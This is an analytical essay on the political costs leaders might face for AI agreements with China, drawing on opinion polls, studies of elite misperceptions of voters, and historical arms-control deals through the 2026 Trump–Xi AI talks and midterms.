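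Trust in China is low, and trust in the United States is not much higher. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to the Singapore accountancy body ISCA. Many Europeans who tell pollsters they want international rules may be imagining rules like the EU's.

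Averages across countries leave out differences that matter to particular leaders. People in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria trusted China more than the United States (The National, 2025). Younger adults trusted China more than older adults did in 19 countries, according to IT-Online, while supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe were more likely to trust the United States and less likely to trust the EU. A European leader who joined an agreement against Washington's wishes could therefore expect attacks from the populist right.

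America's image has worsened in more recent polls. Michigan Public (2026) reported a Pew survey from February to May 2026 in which people viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of 36 countries and territories, including Canada, and the United States more favourably in only six. Canadians, Germans, the French and the British also viewed Xi more favourably than Trump, though many people had little confidence in either. A March poll by Politico found that people in the same four countries increasingly considered China a more dependable partner than the United States.

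These polls measure what people think of the United States and China, not whether they would support joining an AI agreement that included China or siding with the United States against it. Given the results, cooperating with China probably carries less stigma in Canada or Germany than in the United States, and allied leaders can probably no longer count on public approval for following US policy. But the United States and Israel went to war with Iran during the Pew survey, and some of the hostility to the United States may fade when the war ends or a new president takes office.

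People can also find China dependable in trade but not trust it on AI. In the Public First poll, respondents trusted AI models from their own country most. Among foreign models, they trusted Japanese ones most, with American ones close behind. Some strongly trusted Chinese models, while others strongly distrusted them.

### Danger as a reason to arm

*Beyond Killer Robots* gives some reason to doubt that a leader could win support for an agreement by warning people about AI. In January 2026 Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. People rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

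People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Among people with otherwise similar views, each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points more support. The link with perceived benefits was more than four times as strong, at 0.45 points. But the link with risk was fairly consistent across countries and held even for the fully autonomous system, the least popular use everywhere.

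One explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want to face an enemy that has it when their own army doesn't. Another is that people who rate the risks highly are expressing a belief that AI is powerful. Jungherr and colleagues point out that a survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The reason may simply be that some people give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about, which would make unrelated answers rise together. This would also fit another result that surprised the researchers, that people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, not less. But people may want both international rules and a strong army, much as Zhang and Dafoe's American respondents saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation with China.

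If fear of an enemy's AI is the right explanation, warnings would make voters less willing to accept limits that bind only their own country. Limits that also bound the rival, with inspections to verify compliance, would remove much of that fear. But the survey did not ask about agreements, so this is a guess.

For European leaders, the rival that matters may be Russia rather than China. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries surveyed, including Taiwan. If China and the United States accepted a limit on military AI but Russia did not, the limit could therefore be harder to defend in Finland than in the United States.

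Overall, only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people within the same country. A German chancellor and an American president would both face a divided public.

### When the partner has a name

The preference for international rules over national ones is widespread but slight. When Germans chose between the two in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, they picked the international proposal about 54% of the time. The experiment described international rules only as ones that many countries had agreed on, so Germans could easily have pictured France and the Netherlands rather than China. If naming China reversed one in fifteen of the choices for international rules, the advantage would disappear.

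Naming China could also raise support, because rules that leave out one of the two leading AI powers may look pointless. Researchers could test this by adding a list of members to the proposals, with some lists including only allies, some adding China, and some adding both China and Russia. Running the survey in several countries would show whether naming China reduces support more in Japan, where most people still see the United States as ahead, than in Germany, where few do.

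Even then, the answers would be about proposals rather than the leaders who sign them. The experiments on leaders are less reassuring for allied governments. In an experiment by Bassan-Nygate and colleagues, German leaders lost more approval than American ones for empty threats, and Davies and Johns found the British especially unforgiving of failed inducements. A German chancellor could lose approval by promising to stand by Washington and then joining a deal it opposed, and a British prime minister could lose approval if China cheated.

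The leaders of Canada, France and Germany would probably lose less support for cooperating with China on AI than an American president would. Their countries have no AI lead over China to protect, and their voters have become less attached to the United States. The bigger danger for these leaders may be Washington's reaction. Joining an AI agreement with China would be fairly safe if the United States had also signed it. Otherwise, the United States could respond by imposing tariffs or casting doubt on its military protection, and voters might blame their own leader for the consequences even if they liked the agreement.

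## Whether politicians misjudge what voters want

Leaders deciding whether to sign an AI agreement act on the penalty they expect from voters, which may differ from the one voters would impose. If they expect too harsh a reaction, they may turn down agreements that voters would have accepted, and nobody would find out. Political scientists have spent decades checking politicians' guesses about voters, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

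Researchers ask politicians what share of the public, or of their own constituents, supports a policy, then poll those people on whether they support it. The perception gap is the politician's estimate minus the poll result. If a politician guesses that 40% of constituents support a treaty and 60% do, the gap is −20 points. Random errors cancel out across many politicians, so researchers look for errors that mostly run in one direction.

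This measures mistakes about support for a policy. A politician could guess support correctly and still overestimate the penalty by expecting too many opponents to notice the agreement and change their vote because of it.

### Thirty years of wrong guesses on foreign policy

In the 1990s many people in Washington believed that Americans had turned isolationist after the Cold War. Kull and Destler tested that belief in *Misreading the Public* (1999). According to Maynes's review, also titled *Misreading the Public*, they interviewed 88 policy practitioners, including 12 members of Congress, and then hired pollsters from both the Bush and Clinton campaigns to survey the country. The practitioners described a public that opposed foreign aid, disliked the United Nations and did not want American troops in peacekeeping missions. Kull and Destler concluded that all three beliefs were myths. Americans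 did complain that their country acted too much as the dominant world leader, but they wanted to share that role with other countries rather than withdraw.

Kull later helped measure the error. *The Hall of Mirrors* (Bouton, Page and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 450 American leaders, including 100 members of Congress or their senior staff, and 1,195 members of the public.

| Policy | Public in favour | Leaders who thought most people were in favour | Congressional offices that thought so |
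|---|---|---|---|
| Join the International Criminal Court | 76% | 30% | 15% |
| Join the Kyoto climate treaty | 71% | 38% | 29% |
| Make more decisions within the UN | 66% | 26% | 23% |
| Comply when the World Trade Organization rules against the US | 69% | 29% | 29% |
| Take part in UN peacekeeping | 78% | 39% | 32% |
| Use troops to stop a genocide | 75% | 55% | 62% |

Many leaders agreed with the public without knowing it. For example, 70% of them wanted the United States to join the court. The question about the UN is the most relevant to an AI agreement because it included a drawback, that the United States would sometimes have to go along with a policy that was not its first choice. Two-thirds of the public accepted that.

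Congressional offices did little better when they guessed the views of their own constituents. Agreement with the UN statement was 64% where the office thought most constituents agreed and 63% where it thought most disagreed, so the guesses were almost unrelated to constituents' actual views.

*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that the error persisted across seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. The surveys covered 4,852 foreign policy professionals (such as officials, congressional staff, academics and journalists) and 13,687 members of the public. The professionals' average guess of public support was about right on only one of 24 questions, which was about using force to protect oil supplies. On average, 78% of them underestimated support for policies that involve the United States in the world, and 93% overestimated support for policies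 that turn it inward. Their guesses across the questions were almost unrelated to actual support (a correlation of 0.06), whereas in studies of domestic issues the correlation ranges from 0.58 to 0.82.

Kertzer and colleagues explain the error with a model from social psychology. People who guess what a group thinks combine their own opinion with a stereotype of the group, and they rely more on the stereotype when the group seems unlike them. Leaving out random error:

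guess = *D* × *E* + (1 − *D*) × *S*

Here *E* is the guesser's own opinion, *S* is the stereotype of the group, and *D* is how much the guesser sees the group as like themselves, from 0 to 1. Suppose half of Americans support a testing agreement with China, but officials imagine only 25% do (*S* = 25%) and see the public as quite unlike themselves (*D* = 0.2). An official who supports the agreement (*E* = 100%) would guess 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40%. One who opposes it (*E* = 0) would guess 20%. Both guesses are too low, though the supporter's is closer. The surveys showed the same pattern for policies that involve the United States in the world.

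The professionals in these surveys stereotyped the public as inward-looking rather than hawkish. They underestimated support for sending weapons to Ukraine, and 97% of them overestimated opposition to "friendshoring", which moves supply chains to allied countries even if goods then cost more. They expected people to put prices ahead of geopolitics. Officials could therefore underestimate both what voters would give up to compete with China and how readily voters would accept shared rules. AI rules written by the UN would resemble the policies whose support officials underestimated, but none of the 24 questions was much like a slowdown agreed with Beijing, so the surveys don't establish that politicians underestimate support for such an agreement.

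A 2018 experiment in the same study suggests that officials also underestimate how much outside backing raises public approval. It gave 588 professionals and 1,000 members of the public a story in which an African country invades a weaker neighbour, and NATO either supports or opposes military action to push the invader out. NATO's support raised public approval of sending American forces by 19 points, but the professionals' guesses implied a rise of only 4. When NATO supported the action, the professionals underestimated public approval by 43 points.

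However, members of the public also guessed too low on the same question, by 28 points, so only about 15 points of the professionals' error were specific to them. The most educated made the largest errors, and those closer to elections were no more accurate than the rest.

### Voters who are less conservative than politicians think

Politicians also misjudge voters on domestic issues. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, collecting 3,765 responses in all. They compared what politicians in the larger 2014 study guessed about their constituents' views with how 56,200 people from those politicians' districts answered a national survey.

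On all seven issues in the 2014 study, politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were, with an average error of about 14 points. In the average district, 84% of people supported background checks for all gun sales, but politicians guessed 48%. For a ban on assault rifles, actual support was 57% and politicians guessed 39%. For same-sex marriage, the figures were 57% and 50%.

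Republicans made larger errors. They underestimated support for same-sex marriage by 15 points, compared with 2 for Democrats. But Democrats still underestimated support for background checks by 32 points. The errors were similar when Broockman and Skovron counted only people who had voted in 2014, so politicians weren't simply thinking of those who turn out. Politicians did know roughly which districts were more liberal than others, but they misjudged the overall level of support.

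In *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in a majority of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

Researchers disagree about why politicians misjudge what voters want. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear too much from conservatives. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative's office. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) write in *Beyond the mean* that later research has not supported this explanation, and they point out that the bias appears in countries with very different political systems.

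Dias and colleagues also give a reason to think the errors are smaller than they look. They asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale and to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The bias was half as large in the drawings. Politicians usually think of constituents as groups who want different things, and probably put more effort into understanding them at work than into answering a survey. A president with a team of pollsters may make smaller errors than a state legislator filling in a questionnaire.

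Some politicians may even underestimate the penalty for cooperating. In research discussed in an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found that people who influence policy without holding elected office tended to believe the public shared their views. They found less sign of a general conservative bias. If that applied to AI, officials who wanted to race would assume voters did too, while those who wanted an agreement would be too confident that voters would accept it.

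### From a wrong guess to a decision

A wrong guess about what voters want affects policy only if politicians act on it. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen phone calls from constituents, or a single poll of constituents, changed how legislators voted.

In 2020 Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo published an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament considered a military crisis. Members were more willing to use force after reading that the public favoured it, and they believed that going against public opinion would hurt them politically. Politicians' beliefs about public opinion therefore seem to affect their decisions, at least about war.

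Politicians do not seem to reason very differently from other people. Kertzer (2022) reviewed experiments on both elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that the two groups differed less than political scientists often assume. In the 2018 NATO experiment, NATO's support swayed the professionals about as much as the public, but the professionals underestimated how much other people would care about it.

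Politicians may also misjudge how likely voters are to act on their views. Drezner, in *Mind the Gap*, argues that differences between the public and policymakers matter little, because Americans usually don't vote on their foreign policy preferences. Voters may also not know their leaders' positions well enough to punish them. Bouton and colleagues report a 2002 poll about a treaty banning nuclear tests. In states where both senators had voted for the treaty, 69% of people thought their senators would support such a ban, compared with 65% in states where both had voted against it.

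Senators who defied public opinion on a major arms control treaty had little to fear from voters who had not noticed. Voters' ignorance would also protect a senator who voted for an unpopular AI agreement, unless an opponent advertised the vote. It would protect a president less, because a signing ceremony with Xi would be hard to miss.

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo found that security policy mattered about as much as economic policy when they asked citizens in Israel and the United States to choose between parties or candidates, which gives politicians more reason to worry. But these citizens knew each side's position on security because the survey listed it. Politicians may be right that informed voters would punish them but overestimate how many voters will be informed.

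### What is known about AI

The perception-gap studies above do not cover AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, but asked for their own views on AI, not their guesses about what voters want. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%.

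So most of these officials would not need voters to push them towards domestic rules. But county and town officials don't negotiate with China, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Officials this unsure may rely heavily on what they assume voters think.

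Jones saw a disconnect over the AI race between voters and people in power, but a policy that differs from public opinion doesn't prove that leaders have misread it. Leaders may know what voters want and have other reasons for caution.

### Fear of other politicians

Leaders may worry less about the average voter than about other elites, such as legislators, military commanders and senior officials. Elizabeth Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* that these elites are the main constraint on democratic leaders in decisions about war. Leaders have to bargain for their cooperation, and dovish leaders are under particular pressure to reassure hawks.

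These insiders can obstruct an AI agreement in ways that voters can't. A general can testify that it is unsafe, an official can leak its weakest clause, and a senator can hold up unrelated bills. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can stop one that most Americans support. Voters also take cues from insiders, so a president who wins over the leading hawks may hear few complaints from the public, while one who loses them may soon face opposition from both. On this view, a president who sees a poll with 60% support for an agreement can read public opinion correctly and still hesitate because of what insiders might do.

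Leaders fear other politicians partly because they fear voters, since a senator's attack does more damage if voters might believe it. Fear of other politicians also explains caution about a treaty better than caution about a hotline, which a president can set up without a Senate vote. And not all insiders push leaders away from cooperation, since seventeen senators asked Trump to negotiate with Xi.

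### Opinion after a hostile campaign

Politicians care about what voters will think on election day, not what they tell pollsters now. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for opinion that does not yet exist but that events could bring out. Most voters have never considered an AI agreement with China, so a careful politician has to imagine how they would react after months of political attacks over it.

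Suppose 55% of people support an agreement today, but a hostile campaign would reduce support to 45% by the election, or to 30% if China were caught cheating. If the chance of China being caught is one in five, expected support at the election is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 = 42%. A politician who is thinking of the election and tells a researcher that 42% support the agreement would seem 13 points too pessimistic, even though the forecast is correct.

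Some of the measured perception gap may be foresight of this kind. The politicians who guessed 48% support for background checks seemed badly wrong. Two years later, after a campaign, a Maine ballot measure to extend background checks to private gun sales failed with about 48% of the vote. Maine has many gun owners, so the match is partly luck, but support in a poll can clearly fall before a vote. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, support for limits on AI fell by 16 points once people had considered China taking the lead, which suggests that support for these limits could also fall during a campaign.

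Officials can also be wrong about how the public will react. In 1993 the Clinton administration decided to withdraw American troops from Somalia after a battle that killed American soldiers. According to the scholar Cori Dauber, it did so because it presumed the public would turn against the mission, but polls showed that people were far more willing to continue than it assumed. Officials who think the public is isolationist or hostile to China will probably let that stereotype shape their forecasts.

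### Voters as an excuse

Some leaders may prefer racing their rivals on AI to cooperating with them. Blaming voters lets these leaders avoid defending that preference. Their claim that voters would punish cooperation is hard to disprove, because nobody can poll the reaction to an agreement that does not exist. Citing voter opposition also gives a president the same bargaining advantage that Beijing can get by citing public anger in China.

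If voters were the real constraint, policy should follow what leaders think voters want, and it often does not. In the 2004 survey by Bouton and colleagues, only 13% of leaders thought that most people wanted higher defence spending. Leaders were mostly right, since only 29% of the public wanted it, yet defence spending had risen by 35% since 2001. In the summer of 2004, the House of Representatives voted by 241 to 166, largely along party lines, to penalize some countries that had joined the International Criminal Court. In districts whose members voted for the penalties, 76% of people wanted the United States to join the court, compared with 73% in the other districts.

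Trump has been openly willing to defy polls. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, September 2026) described him as at odds with public opinion on AI, tariffs and the war with Iran. At the time, 57% of Americans gave him poor marks for his handling of AI and 23% approved. Those ratings haven't deterred him, so fear of worse ones is unlikely to be his only reason for refusing an agreement.

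But Trump may believe that voters are on his side. Zapler writes that the worse Trump's poll numbers get, the more he insists that people agree with him. Congressional offices showed a similar tendency in 2004. Offices that disagreed with most of their constituents wrongly assumed agreement 56% of the time, while offices that agreed with most of them recognized this only 39% of the time. So when a politician opposes an AI agreement and says that voters do too, it is hard to tell whether the claim is an excuse or a sincere mistake.

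### Telling these reasons apart

An experiment with congressional staff could help show whether politicians misjudge what voters want. Researchers would describe the same agreement with China to all of them. One group would see an ordinary poll showing that most voters supported it. A second would see a poll showing that most people still supported it after watching attack ads and reading that China had cheated. A third would learn that leading hawks in their own party had privately promised to defend the agreement, and a fourth would get no additional information. All would then say whether they would advise their member of Congress to support it.

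| Main reason for caution | What should raise support |
|---|---|
| Misjudging voters' current views | Either poll |
| Expecting opinion to turn | Mainly the poll taken after the attacks |
| Fear of other politicians | Mainly the hawks' promise |
| Preferring to race | None of them |

The results would be less clear-cut than the table, because many politicians will have several of these reasons at once. Congress is also so small that the experiment would detect only large effects. With 50 offices in each group, chance could move the difference between two groups by about 20 percentage points either way. Studying state legislators would allow a larger sample, but they don't vote on treaties.

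Researchers could learn more by asking politicians for several guesses instead of one: how many people support the agreement now, how many would after a hostile campaign, how many would if China cheated, and how many votes the politician would lose in each case. They could check the first three guesses against a survey experiment with the same stages. Only the last is about the cooperation penalty, and checking it would require an election.

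For now, leaders' behaviour offers some clues about whom they fear. Keeping cooperation quiet helps a leader who fears voters more than one who fears generals and senators, because generals and senators will usually find out. Trump rejected cooperation on the day the two governments announced their AI incident channel. Washington insiders knew about the channel, so his tough words were probably meant for voters, unless he disagreed with his own officials.

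## What happened to leaders who made deals with rivals

Surveys of voters and politicians mostly concern deals that nobody has signed, but several presidents have made real deals with rivals. Their approval ratings before and after signing give some idea of whether voters punished them.

### Why past deals are a biased sample

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control treaties that American presidents have signed with the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945. Congress approved 13 of them. The Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests, and President Jimmy Carter withdrew SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, before the Senate voted.

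That encouraging record may understate the penalty for making deals, because presidents choose which deals to sign and avoid the ones they think would hurt them. As an invented example, suppose presidents could sign any of 100 deals. Sixty would each lower their approval by 1 point and forty would each lower it by 10 points, so the average penalty is 4.6 points. If they sign 50 of the 1-point deals and only 5 of the 10-point deals, the average penalty among signed deals is (50 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 55 = 1.8 points. Someone who studied only the signed deals would think the average penalty was less than half its true size.

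Presidents also choose when to make deals with rivals. Ronald Reagan and Barack Obama both made their best-known ones in their second terms, when they could not run for re-election.

Deals that met heavy opposition are therefore more informative than easy successes. The table includes two of each, with approval ratings from Gallup.

| Deal | Approval before | Approval after | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
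| Opening to China and arms accords, 1972 | 49% in January | 56% in March, about 60% in late May | Senate approved the accords 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | About 30% | About 30% | Withdrawn before a Senate vote |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | About 50% | About 50% | Senate approved it 93–5 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | About 46% | About 46% | 58 of 100 senators opposed it |

None of the four presidents lost much approval in the months around their deals. The deals may still have lowered their approval by a few points, because other news could have hidden a loss that small.

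### Nixon in 1972

Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972 and signed two arms agreements in Moscow in May. One limited defences against missiles, and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. His approval rose after each trip, and in November he won 49 states. The economy was growing and American troops were leaving Vietnam, so the trips were not the only reason for his popularity.

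Voters who thought Nixon was too soft on communism could vote for other candidates. John Ashbrook, a conservative congressman who objected to the opening to China, ran against him in the Republican primaries and never won much more than a tenth of the vote. John Schmitz, another conservative critic of Nixon's trip to China, ran as a third-party candidate in November and won 1.4%. Both men also attacked Nixon on other issues, so even these small figures probably overstate how many votes he lost because of the deals.

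Nixon still worried about hawks in Congress. In a message sent during the Moscow summit and quoted by Kreps and colleagues, his aide Alexander Haig predicted trouble with the Republican right but added that they had "nowhere else to go." The White House courted Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, by backing his demand that any later treaty give both sides equal limits. It also promised military leaders a new submarine and bomber, which Nixon wanted anyway.

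### Carter and SALT II

Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, when about three in ten Americans approved of his performance. Polls that year found that large majorities favoured an arms agreement with the Soviet Union. When pollsters named SALT II, support was much lower and many people had no opinion.

The main struggle was in the Senate. Carter had already cancelled the B-1 bomber, and critics saw the treaty as another sign of weakness. Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The White House then turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. Nunn offered to support the treaty if Carter raised defence spending by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, instead of the 3% Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, then announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on the treaty.

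Public approval doesn't explain the failure. After Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November, Americans rallied behind Carter and his approval rose above 50%, so he was far more popular when he withdrew SALT II than when he signed it. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who judged that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August, when Carter's ratings were still very low.

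Carter lost the 1980 election to Reagan, who had opposed SALT II. But inflation was above 10% and the hostages were still in Iran, so the defeat is weak evidence of how voters felt about the treaty. A politician might still understandably remember it as a warning.

### Reagan and the INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Conservative activists bought newspaper advertisements comparing Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement. Most Americans supported the treaty, Reagan's approval stayed near 50%, and 91% of the Republican senators who voted backed the treaty.

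The Republican primaries to succeed Reagan tested the party's voters more directly. Vice President George Bush supported the treaty, while Jack Kemp, Pat Robertson, Pete du Pont and Alexander Haig opposed it. None of the four came close to winning the nomination. Bush may have won for other reasons, but attacking the treaty was evidently not enough to beat him.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal of July 2015 is the best test of how voters respond to an unpopular agreement. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. In July, Pew Research Center found that 33% of Americans approved of the deal and 45% disapproved. By September, after a summer of political attacks on the deal, 21% approved and 49% disapproved. A July poll by the Washington Post and ABC News described the terms and found 56% in favour, so the wording of the question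 mattered here too.

Support for the deal fell by 12 points, but Obama's approval stayed in the mid-40s. Many people who stopped supporting the deal apparently didn't change their minds about him. Most opponents were probably Republicans who had disapproved of Obama for years.

Congress treated the Iran nuclear deal much more harshly than voters treated Obama. All 54 Republican senators and four Democrats, including Schumer, opposed it. Obama had avoided calling it a treaty, which would have needed 67 votes in favour, so its opponents needed 60 votes to bring a resolution against it to a final vote. They had 58. The deal survived, but Trump withdrew from it in 2018. The next president could abandon an AI agreement made the same way just as easily, and China would know that before signing.

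### What doves have to give up

A dovish president can get a deal through Congress, but usually has to give legislators more in return than a hawk would. Kreps and colleagues call the difference a ratification premium and use a mathematical model to explain it.

In the model, each politician values both spending at home and an advantage over the rival. Let *m* be the share of the country's resources spent on its military, *r* the rival's share, and *g* how much the politician values the advantage. The politician's satisfaction is:

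(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

As military spending rises, the first part falls and the second part rises. The ideal level of spending is *m* = √(*g* × *r*) − *r*, so hawks, who have a higher *g*, want to spend more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival spends 10% of its resources on its military and the United States spends 15%. A dove with *g* = 0.4 would ideally spend 10%, so would want to cut even if the rival did not. A moderate with *g* = 0.625 would ideally spend 15%, so would see no reason to cut. But if the rival cut its spending to 5%, the moderate's ideal would fall to about 13%.

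A moderate president would sign only if the rival seemed likely to comply, so a senator who knows less than the president can learn from the signature. A dove's signature doesn't help, because a dove wants arms cuts either way, so the senator looks to a better-informed colleague, such as Nunn, who can ask the president for something in return for an endorsement.

A hawkish expert's endorsement of a deal is useful even if everyone knows the president made concessions to get it. The expert would demand much larger concessions to support a deal that the rival was likely to break, so modest ones suggest that the deal is safe. These concessions are usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover.

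Obama, who had a reputation as a dove, found it harder than George W. Bush to win Senate approval for a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Bush's 2002 treaty had weak provisions for checking compliance, and no senator voted against it. Obama's New START had similar terms and a new inspection system, but passed by only 71 to 26. To win votes, Obama promised $80 billion to modernize nuclear weapons and later raised that to about $85 billion. Since Bush's treaty, relations with Russia had worsened and Democrats and Republicans had grown further apart, so Obama's reputation explains only part of the difference.

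The public barely noticed this argument. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey taken shortly before the vote, in which most people supported New START but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Opposition to the nuclear test ban in 1999 also came from the Senate, which rejected it with only 7% of Republicans in favor. According to Bower (2008), the rejection was widely seen as the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency.

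A Democratic president who wanted an AI treaty might have to offer senators more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports. The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama made similar promises. China might object, because the military could also use its extra computing power to train the kind of AI the treaty was meant to limit. More groups would also demand concessions, because an AI treaty would affect some of the world's richest companies, while few businesses lobby over arms treaties.

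### The talks with China in 2026

The AI agreements that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 required much less of either country than an arms treaty would. Their first AI talks that year, in Beijing in May, ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). At the Washington summit in September, the two governments established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits," with another round due by November, according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

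The summit produced no binding limits. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments." Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before Trump and Xi met. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The two governments announced no limits on training AI, no common tests and no inspections.

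Voters had little to judge, and the AI talks competed with other news for attention. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a summit with more pomp than substance, which also covered tariffs, coal exports and two pandas for an American zoo. The closest polling evidence is Trump's low rating on China policy in late September, but that covers trade and Taiwan as well as AI.

The talks were also hard for Democrats to attack in the midterm campaign, because seventeen Democratic senators were asking for more cooperation on AI safety. Schumer's attack that month was about chips. Republican hawks were the most likely to call the talks a surrender, but they had little reason to attack their own president weeks before an election. A Democratic president who had agreed to the same channel might have faced much stronger criticism.

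### Why Trump's approval is a poor test

Trump's overall approval can't show whether the talks lost him support. AP-NORC (2026) put it at 33% in late July and 31% from 24 to 28 September, during and just after the Washington summit. Chance alone could produce a change of nearly five points between those two polls. Approval of his handling of the economy fell by more, from 32% to 26%.

Comparing a leader's approval before and after talks can be misleading, as the May talks show. Trump's approval was 33% in April and 37% in mid-May. If the talks caused the changes in his approval, then talking to Xi about AI raised it by four points in spring and lowered it by two in autumn.

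Prices and the war with Iran mattered far more to most people. In October, 80% disapproved of how Trump was handling the cost of living, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026). His approval had reached a low of 32% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended four days before the summit talks. People who still approved of him by then had done so through high prices and a war, so they were unlikely to stop supporting him because of a hotline.

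Roytburg reported that Trump also rejected AI guardrails in public while his officials were discussing them with China. Some voters who would have liked the talks may therefore not have given him credit for them.

### How much AI counted in the midterms

Polls give very different answers about how much AI mattered to voters in 2026, mainly because they let people choose different numbers of issues. An AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October let people name many. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives these results:

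| Issue | Named among the most important to their vote |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| AI | 35% |

These figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five issues. Far fewer people picked AI when they had to choose. In the poll that Jain reported, only 6% of registered voters had put it in their top two issues. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

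Quinnipiac's finding that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails is therefore better evidence of opinion than of votes. If those voters were as likely as anyone else to care about AI, then between 4% (0.71 × 6%) and 25% (0.71 × 35%) of voters both wanted guardrails and considered AI important. Most of them already preferred a party. If one in ten of them would have crossed party lines over AI, which is only a guess, the issue could have changed between 0.4% and 2.5% of votes. An agreement with China is a smaller and less familiar part of the issue, so it would probably have changed fewer.

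Local data centres were the AI issue that clearly reached voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities didn't want one built in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. CBS News (2026) also reports that in Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, voters who opposed building them locally backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat.

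But most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. If people stay with their party despite disliking something that may be built near their homes, few are likely to leave it over a communication channel with Beijing.

Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This suggests that a candidate could campaign more on the issue in future, perhaps after an accident or a large rise in unemployment.

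### From a less popular deal to lost votes

The Iran deal became much less popular without visibly hurting Obama's approval. The following example uses only invented numbers to show how a similar drop in a deal's popularity could affect an election.

Out of 1,000 voters, 510 plan to vote for the president's party and 490 for the other party. Approval of an AI agreement with China falls from 50% to 38% after opponents attack it for months, so 120 voters have turned against it.

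Half of those 120 were already planning to vote for the other party, which leaves 60. If one in ten of these considers AI a top issue, only 6 might act on their new opinion. Suppose 2 of them switch parties, 2 stay at home and 2 vote as they had planned. The president's party then gets 50.7% of the vote (506 votes to 492), down from 51.0%. A 12-point drop in approval of the deal has therefore reduced its vote share by 0.3 points.

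Suppose the attacks also make AI a top issue for four in ten of the 60 voters. Of those 24 voters, 8 switch parties, 8 stay home and 8 vote as planned. The president's party then loses the election by 494 votes to 498, with 49.8% of the vote.

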